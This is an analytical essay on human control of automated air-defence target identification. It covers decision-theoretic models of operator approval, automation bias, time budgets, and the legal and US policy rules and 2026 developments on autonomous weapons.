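Time pressure also causes errors. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), participants had a written rule for labelling tracks on a simulated radar screen "hostile" or "non-hostile", but still made mistakes when time was short. The researchers therefore estimated how each person's error rates varied with the number of tracks to classify.

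*Teammates Instead of Tools* reports a drone task in which people identified targets with different amounts of help from a machine. Performance was better, and stress and workload were lower, when the machine proposed a decision for consent or acted unless vetoed than when it gave only advice or no help. The consent and veto modes resemble Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. One participant complained of "not having any control and just reviewing". The machine may have been good at the task, so the better performance does not show that people caught more of its mistakes.

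### A model of approval

Suppose a machine proposes the label "hostile" for a share *h* of hostiles and a share *f* of friends, and the crew fires only if an operator approves. The operator rejects wrong proposals with probability *v* and right ones with probability *u*. With kill probability *k*, the outcomes are

share of hostiles killed = *h*(1 − *u*)*k*

share of friends killed = *f*(1 − *v*)*k*

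An operator who approves everything has *u* = *v* = 0, and the result is the same as automatic fire. An operator who rejects half of all proposals at random has *u* = *v* = 0.5. This halves the numbers of both friends and hostiles killed, so a shot is as likely as before to be a mistake.

An operator's approval is therefore evidence about the target, like another sensor reading. It multiplies the odds that the target is hostile by (1 − *u*)/(1 − *v*), which exceeds 1 only if the operator rejects wrong proposals (with probability *v*) more often than right ones (with probability *u*).

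That alone does not make approval worthwhile, because each right proposal that the operator rejects lets a hostile through. If missiles are free, the gain exceeds this loss when

*v*/*u* > (right proposals / wrong proposals) / (*C_F*/*C_H*)

With Ralston's hypothetical declaration rates, the machine proposes "hostile" for 12.8 per cent of hostiles and 0.06 per cent of friends. In a contested area with 100 hostile and 900 friendly tracks, it makes on average about 12.8 right proposals and 0.54 wrong ones, or nearly 24 right proposals for each wrong one. If destroying a friend is nine times as bad as letting a hostile through, requiring the operator's approval does less expected harm than automatic fire only if the operator is at least 2.6 times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a right one.

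### When nearly every aircraft is friendly

Now suppose the same system, with the same rule, watches a quiet area that differs only in its mix of aircraft, with 999 friends and one hostile. It makes on average 0.13 right proposals and 0.60 wrong ones, so about 82 per cent of its proposals are wrong.

The table adds an operator with independent evidence and a sensitivity of 2. With the best criterion for the contested area, this operator approves 93 per cent of right proposals and 30 per cent of wrong ones. This leniency is reasonable because wrong proposals are rare there.

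| Area | Who decides | Hostiles killed | Friends killed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | Machine alone | 12.8 | 0.54 | 92.0 |
| Contested | Operator, best criterion | 11.9 | 0.16 | 89.5 |
| Contested | Nobody fires | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Quiet | Machine alone | 0.13 | 0.60 | 6.3 |
| Quiet | Operator, criterion from contested area | 0.12 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| Quiet | Operator, best criterion | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
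| Quiet | Nobody fires | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

*Averages per 1,000 tracks, from Ralston's hypothetical sensor values and an invented operator. C_F = 9, C_H = 1, k = 1 and missiles are free.*

If the operator moves to the quiet area and keeps the old criterion, three in five approved shots will kill a friend, and the expected loss will be 2.5 times that of never firing. With the best criterion for the quiet area, an operator who has spent months approving nearly every proposal would have to reject 99.8 per cent of wrong proposals and 81 per cent of right ones, and would still do only slightly better than never firing.

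Nothing in an individual proposal would prompt that change. Proposals in both areas come from the same two joint readings, with the same likelihood ratios, so a wrong proposal in the quiet area looks just like the correct ones the operator used to approve.

Experience in the contested area also gives operators little practice with wrong proposals. An operator who has handled 25 proposals there has a 36 per cent chance of never having seen a wrong one. In the quiet area, a proposal appears only about once in every 1,400 tracks, so the operator may face the first one before anyone has noticed that most are now wrong.

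### When the operator sees only the machine's data

The operator in the table has evidence that the machine lacks. Without that evidence, the operator's approval can do very little, because the machine has already ranked the readings in the best possible order.

An operator who sees only the two joint readings behind a "hostile" proposal could reject the weaker one. This would stop 83 per cent of wrong proposals but also 79 per cent of right ones. The ratio *v*/*u* is about 1.06, well below the 2.6 needed in the contested area, so the expected loss there would rise from 92 to 98.

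The argument assumes the machine uses the data correctly. If it doesn't, an operator with the same display could notice that a report belongs to a different track, or that the software is ignoring a reading. An operator in the quiet area who knows that only one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile could rightly reject every proposal, but the useful information there is the prior, which a commander could also give to the machine.

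*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The paper points out that including a person may still be worthwhile when they have information the AI lacks.

### Evidence from outside the system

Suppose that before approving a shot, the operator asks an air traffic controller whether the aircraft is a known flight. The controller recognises 90 per cent of friends and mistakes 5 per cent of hostiles for known flights (both figures are invented). If the operator rejects every proposal to shoot at an aircraft that the controller calls a known flight, *v* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.05. The number of friends killed falls by 90 per cent in both areas, and the expected cost in the contested area falls from 92.0 to 88.3.

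However, *v* applies only to friends that the machine has already labelled hostile, and these differ from ordinary traffic. Many may have failed transponders or be off their planned routes, which would make them hard for the controller to recognise too. If the controller recognises only 40 per cent of them, six times as many friends will die as the 90 per cent figure suggests. A force that tests its controllers on ordinary traffic will therefore overestimate how many of the machine's mistakes they catch.

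Even at 90 per cent, the check would not justify firing in the quiet area, because the expected loss would be 1.4, compared with 1.0 for never firing. With *u* still at 0.05, *v* would have to be nearly 0.98 to justify firing there.

Adding a second person at the same console is a weaker safeguard than adding another source of evidence. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in personnel selection, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as prone to the bias as individuals.

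### Showing how reliable a proposal is

Operators cannot adjust their criterion correctly unless they know how often the machine is wrong. Bryant summarises experiments on a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to a soldier's transponder. Like IFF, it cannot prove that a target that does not reply is an enemy. Participants were poor at estimating the device's reliability, but relied on it more appropriately when the researchers told them the true figure. In another experiment, participants also relied on it more appropriately when a single display combined the identification and its reliability.

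The figure has to apply to the current traffic. A display showing "96 per cent of proposals are correct" would be accurate in the contested area but badly wrong in the quiet one, where only 18 per cent are. If the software used the current prior, the probabilities shown for the two joint readings would be 0.96 and 0.97 in the contested area, and 0.17 and 0.21 in the quiet one. The operator could then see when a proposal no longer justifies a shot.

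High displayed confidence may also discourage people from checking. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. An operator could likewise check a proposal too little and still trust that check too much.

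### Training on errors that rarely occur

In the contested area, an operator would have to handle about 500 proposals to meet 20 wrong ones. A simulator can present 20 wrong proposals in an afternoon, including cases with friendly aircraft whose transponders are dead and sources that repeat each other's mistakes. This training might improve sensitivity by teaching operators what wrong proposals have in common. It can also shift the criterion, so that after a course in which half of all proposals were wrong, an operator might reject too many right ones in the contested area. Instructors would therefore need to have trainees practise with several mixes of traffic and tell them which one applies.

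Training may help, though the evidence is indirect. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Experience alone is less dependable. It reduced but did not remove the effect of wrong suggestions on radiologists. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook problems that the automation had missed.

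### Choosing which cases to refer

Operators have more time for each case if the machine refers fewer. Kaza and colleagues calculate a referral index for every case, which is the expected loss if the machine decides alone minus the expected loss if a person decides. For a given workload, the machine should refer the cases with the highest index.

In an invented example, suppose that an operator handling few cases fires at 90 per cent of hostiles and 5 per cent of friends, while an overloaded operator fires at 80 per cent of hostiles and 15 per cent of friends. The penalties are again 9 and 1, and every missile destroys its target.

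| Machine's probability of hostile | Machine decides alone | Operator with few cases | Overloaded operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Referral is most useful at 0.90, the engagement threshold, and slightly harmful at 0.99. Kaza and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in their radar-screen experiment over a policy that set the number of referrals without using the data on each case. The best policy in the fact-checking study also automated the high-confidence cases and referred the uncertain ones to people.

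Both methods depend on the machine estimating its own uncertainty accurately. In the quiet area, a machine with an outdated prior would calculate a probability of about 0.96 for a proposal whose true probability is 0.17. It might then decide the case alone when a person's judgement was most needed. Kaza and colleagues also assume that, for a given true identity, the person's evidence is independent of the machine's, and that referred cases are no harder for a person than others. Neither assumption is safe if the same fault distorts both the machine's evidence and the person's.

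### Updating the rule with the prior

The most effective remedy in this example is to change the machine's rule. If the threshold took account of the new prior, the machine would propose nothing, because no joint reading would reach the threshold, as in Ralston's area where 99 per cent of aircraft were friendly. The expected cost would be 1.00 per 1,000 tracks, almost the same as with an operator who had adjusted perfectly to the quiet area, and it would not depend on anyone breaking a habit.

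The area may not stay quiet. If 100 of the next 1,000 aircraft are hostile and the rule has not changed back, the defence will let all of them through, at a cost of 100 instead of 89.5. Someone therefore has to update the prior both when hostile aircraft become more common and when they become rarer.

The sensor readings can help show whether the traffic has changed. The two joint readings that lead to a "hostile" proposal under the original rule should appear about 13 times per 1,000 tracks in the contested area and less than once in the quiet one. If the traffic still matched the contested area's, the chance of seeing fewer than four in 1,000 tracks would be below one in 1,000. Software could keep counting these readings after the rule had changed and warn the crew if they became more frequent. A failed interrogator or a batch of faulty transponders would also raise the count, so the crew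 would need to check for these faults before concluding that more hostiles had arrived.

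## Human control and the rules for automated engagement

People can control an automated defence without approving each shot. A commander can change the prior or the engagement threshold, for example when a system moves to a quiet area, and the new value affects every later decision that uses it. Other people can limit where and when the system operates, approve or veto a shot, or shut the system down.

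### Where people can intervene

| Control | What the person must know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Set costs, priors and thresholds | Who is likely to be flying, how often each sensor errs, how bad each error would be | Hours or days |
| Limit the area, the period and the type of target | Which friendly and civil aircraft will enter the area in that period | Minutes or hours |
| Approve a shot | Something about the aircraft that the machine has missed or misused | Seconds or minutes |
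| Veto an automatic shot | The same, and when the machine will fire | Until launch |
| Stop the system | Whether its mistakes form a pattern, and what a shutdown would leave undefended | Until the next launch |

The early controls can prevent many mistakes. Suppose 30 friendly aircraft an hour fly past a battery, and its software labels 0.06 per cent of them hostile, as in Ralston's hypothetical example. If automatic fire stays on around the clock, the battery will shoot at about three friendly aircraft a week. If the commander knows when a 20-minute attack is coming and activates automatic fire only for its duration, ten friendly aircraft are at risk, and a mistake occurs about once in 170 activations.

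A limit on the type of target works best if it uses something the radar measures directly. For example, a ban on automatic fire at anything slower than 400 metres per second would protect an airliner cruising at 240. A rule to fire only at missiles is weaker, because it depends on the software identifying missiles correctly, and Patriot's software misclassified a Tornado jet as one. But speed limits do little to separate drones from other traffic, since a drone at 50 metres per second is about as fast as a helicopter or a light aircraft.

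### A time budget for a missile and a drone

Suppose, using invented figures, that a defence has to destroy each attacker at least 4 kilometres away. A missile detected at 25 kilometres and flying at 700 metres per second reaches the 4-kilometre line in 30 seconds. The defence needs ten of those seconds to establish a track and prepare a launcher, and an interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second needs another four to reach the line. This leaves the crew 16 seconds to decide.

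| | Fast missile | Drone detected early | Drone detected late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 25 km | 25 km | 6 km |
| Speed | 700 m/s | 50 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Time to reach the 4 km line | 30 s | 420 s | 40 s |
| Track and launcher | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's flight to the line | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Left for the decision | 16 s | 406 s | 26 s |
| Left if the crew wants time for a second shot | 0.7 s | 397 s | 17 s |

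The last row allows five seconds for the crew to judge the first shot. Against the fast missile, the second interceptor must leave within 26 seconds of detection, so the first must arrive by the 21st second. The missile is then 10.3 kilometres away, and the first interceptor must have left 10.3 seconds earlier. That leaves 0.7 seconds for a decision, which is too little time for a person to check anything.

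A slow drone allows nearly seven minutes (406 seconds) if the radar detects it at the same distance. The radar may detect a small, low-flying drone much later, and if it does so at 6 kilometres, the crew has only 26 seconds. If 40 drones arrive together and one operator checks them in turn, the 406 seconds allow about ten seconds for each drone, less than for the single missile.

The time available for a veto depends on when the software fires. If it launches as soon as it has a track on the incoming missile and an available launcher, the operator has no time for a veto and can only abort the interceptor during its 10.6-second flight. If it waits until the last moment, the operator has 16 seconds to veto the launch, but a second shot is no longer possible. A supervisor who wants to stop the whole system also needs time to recognise the problem. If the system launches every ten seconds and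 the supervisor takes 30 seconds to react, it will launch three more interceptors before it stops.

If the operator runs out of time to check a proposal to fire, a system that requires approval holds fire, while one that allows only a veto fires, as in Patriot's two modes. The usual losses are 1 for failing to fire when the proposal is right and 9 for firing when it is wrong. In the contested area of the earlier example, where 96 per cent of the machine's proposals were right, the expected loss is 0.96 if the system holds fire and 0.36 if it fires. In the quiet area, where 18 per cent were right, the expected losses are 0.18 and about 7.4. A veto is therefore better in the contested area and approval in the quiet one, so a force that moves a system between the two areas should change the mode as well as the threshold.

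### Legal duties at the nodes

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties of forces as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions to protect them.

The principle of distinction applies to the tree's branch for civil aircraft. It doesn't protect a friendly fighter from its own side, because the fighter is a military object, so commanders have to protect it through their own rules. Proportionality matters even when the target is certainly hostile, since wreckage may fall on a town or a missile may lock on to a nearby airliner, and the basic tree has no branch for either outcome.

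The legal duty to take precautions affects the choice to look again before firing. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to cancel an attack if the target proves to be civilian. Its detailed rules mainly concern attacks that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions". What is feasible depends partly on how the system is designed. In the missile example, an operator with 16 seconds might compare the track with the airline schedule, but software set to fire early enough for a second shot would prevent that check.

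The protocol also says that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed, in case of doubt, not to serve a military one. The presumption about objects would apply to an aircraft that the air defence crew knows is an airliner but suspects of a military mission. It is less clear how it applies to an unidentified aircraft, because the crew doesn't know whether the aircraft is an airliner. The protocol doesn't set a probability threshold for doubt.

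An analyst can represent the duty to protect airliners as a limit on the probability that the target is an airliner, separate from the losses assigned to each outcome. Suppose, using invented values, that an aircraft is hostile with probability 0.98 and an airliner with probability 0.02. Destroying an airliner is a loss of 100, and letting a hostile aircraft through is a loss of 50. If firing the missile itself carries no loss and the missile is certain to hit, the expected loss is 2 from shooting and 49 from holding fire, so minimising expected loss strongly favours shooting. A rule against firing when the probability of an airliner exceeds 1 per cent would still forbid the shot. A commander who regards protecting airliners as a duty could set such a limit and accept the extra losses.

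The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, gives airliners further protection. States added Article 3 *bis* after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. It requires them not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The article preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, and under another article the convention does not restrict their freedom of action in war. Even in wartime, an ordinary airliner remains a civilian object under the law of war. Article 3 *bis* makes no express exception for a crew that mistakes an airliner for an attacker, and it does not specify how certain the crew must be before firing.

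### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

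The directive mainly distinguishes systems by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type of aircraft. An autonomous system can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit this definition.

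Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against time-critical or saturation attacks. These systems may engage only "materiel" targets. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the definition of "materiel", so its own text does not settle whether a crewed aircraft counts. A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

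The exemption removes the senior review, but designers must still test the system, obtain a legal review and allow for human judgment. The supervisor must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive sets no minimum time for the supervisor to intervene, so a system that allowed 10.6 seconds to abort might meet the definition even if nobody could check a target that quickly.

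Several other requirements address problems in the earlier cases. A system that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or ask the operator for further input. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The tactical director whose order caused a Patriot launch in April 2003 was not clear about that distinction. Forces must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests, such as a move from contested to quiet airspace.

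Pentagon practice may fall short of this last requirement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. Some projects were in early stages and not all were weapons, so the survey is limited evidence about air defence.

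The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. Forces need not seek the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive thus accepts the trade-off in the decision tree, but it gives no cost ratio or error rate, so the commander or programme office has to supply them.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

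As of March 2026, the directive's latest update dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). President Trump ordered a new update in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon had 90 days to issue it and must review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

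The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). This standard concerns who has authority. If it replaced the 2023 standard, which concerns judgment, the change would matter because a system could fire under valid orders from every level of command without anyone having judged the particular attack.

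The memorandum also requires agencies to use contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or prevent its use, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. A supplier who discovered a dangerous fault would then have to persuade the military to shut the system down.

The US armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The chapter suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems, and it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two positions are compatible if the official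 was describing present practice.

Definitions are also in dispute. CSIS would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, identification software for air defence could need review even if a person fired every missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

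Under the directive, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a section on notification of these waivers, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises.

In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* says legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Moving a battery from a battlefield to an American airport should count as such a change, because nearly all the aircraft around it will be civil. The order does not change the rules for using these weapons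 in operations.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible.

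The disagreement is largely about that status. Before the conference, the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

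Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where decisions do not need consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations through a committee resolution a month earlier. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention. Such a process could avoid a veto, but it could bind the major military powers only if they chose to join.

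The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This proposal would probably restrict a predictable defence against missiles and drones rather than ban it. A system that fired automatically at crewed aircraft would be harder to classify, because its target is a machine with people inside.

### Arguments over approving each shot

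The time available only partly supports the argument for automatic fire that a saturation attack leaves no time for approval. Against one fast missile, a crew that needs approval can't use shoot-look-shoot, but it can spend 16 seconds on the decision and then fire two interceptors together. This is just as likely to stop the missile, so the only drawback of requiring approval is that it uses more interceptors. If ten missiles arrive at once, however, one operator has 1.6 seconds for each, which is too little time to make a real decision.

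Opponents of automatic fire can accept it against a fast, low-flying missile attacking a ship and still reject it against other targets. Few friendly aircraft fly low towards a ship at 700 metres per second, so a mistake is unlikely. A single drone or an approaching aircraft usually leaves more time to decide and is easier to misidentify. The American exemption for local defence makes a similar distinction, although it covers any "time-critical" attack, and commanders could interpret that term broadly.

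Supporters also argue that machines may misidentify aircraft less often than crews do. Their best example is the Vincennes incident, in which the computer was right and the crew was wrong. The Patriot shootdowns are evidence against this argument, and none of these cases provides an error rate. A fair test would give crews and software the same tracks, including damaged friendly aircraft and unfamiliar types, and count how often each mistook non-hostile aircraft for hostile ones and hostile aircraft for non-hostile ones.

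Even if software made fewer mistakes than crews on average, it might make them in clusters. In an invented example, ten crews each face a friendly aircraft, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of destroying it. Software running all ten batteries has a 0.5 per cent chance of a fault that makes every battery fire and hit. The expected loss is 0.1 aircraft with crews and 0.05 with software, but the software fault would destroy all ten aircraft, a loss that is practically impossible with independent crews. If the aircraft arrive one after another and a supervisor stops the system after the first loss, the software's expected loss falls to 0.005, so the supervisor prevents nine-tenths of the expected losses without checking any individual target.

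The main objection to automatic fire is that nobody can judge an attack properly before its circumstances are known. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The value of a target, the civilians at risk and the precautions available can all change after someone sets the firing threshold. A person on the spot may also notice something that the sensors don't detect or the rules don't cover.

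Supporters can answer that commanders already decide much in advance. A crew under weapons free fires at unknown aircraft because of a standing order, and a crew with ten seconds to act can do little more than apply its instructions. But the crew can still refuse. The answer is also more convincing when a commander sets a threshold for 20 minutes in airspace closed to civil traffic than when the same threshold applies for a month beneath an air route, because far more unforeseen circumstances can arise in the second case.

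Opponents add that responsibility becomes unclear, because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where. After a mistaken shot, the developer could blame the prior, the intelligence staff who supplied the prior could blame the threshold, and the commander could blame the sensors. The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to act with care and within the law, but a friendly aircraft could still be shot down even if they all did so.

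Human approval does not always settle who is responsible. US Central Command found no negligence in the loss of the Tornado, although a crew had decided to fire. If a system gives its operator 0.7 seconds to approve a shot, the operator is formally responsible for a choice that designers and commanders have already made.

### What an investigator would need

A detailed record can reduce this uncertainty, because different people supply the inputs to the tree.

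| Record | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| The prior, its source, and the area and period it covers | Whether intelligence staff misjudged the traffic |
| The costs or threshold, and who approved them | How much risk the command had accepted |
| The software version and assumed sensor error rates | Whether developers overstated the system's accuracy |
| Each reading, with its time, track and original source | Whether the software counted evidence twice or attached it to the wrong aircraft |
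| Equipment faults and failed messages | Whether the unit's own equipment explains a missing reply |
| The operator's display, actions and response time | What the operator could have known and checked |
| The aircraft's true identity, once known | Whether the label was right |

Investigators need the original readings as well as the final probability. In the earlier example of a repeated IFF failure, they could not discover without those readings that the shot depended on counting one missing reply twice.

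Separate records also let an investigator check the prior, the assumed share of hostile aircraft in the area. The weaker of the two joint readings that Ralston's system labels "hostile" has a likelihood ratio of 202.5. With an engagement threshold of 0.90, that reading justifies a shot only if more than about 4.3 per cent of the aircraft in the area are hostile. If the software assumed 10 per cent and intelligence reports at the time indicated 1 per cent, the main error was in the prior, and the operator might have had no way to see it.

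For a learned classifier, the records must also include the version used and its inputs so that an investigator can rerun it, because a later version might label the aircraft differently. The directive requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be auditable by "relevant personnel", but it does not list the records to keep. That term may also exclude foreign or civil investigators, who would have the strongest interest in the loss of an airliner.

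The system should keep the same records when the operator rejects a proposal or runs out of time, so that analysts can calculate error rates. Response times are especially useful. If an operator approved 200 proposals in about a second each, investigators would know that the operator had not really checked them.

Forces also need to record why they allowed a system to operate. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the October 2026 order on anti-drone weapons requires officials to give written reasons when they refuse a request to use one, but someone investigating a mistaken shot would need the reasons for the approval.
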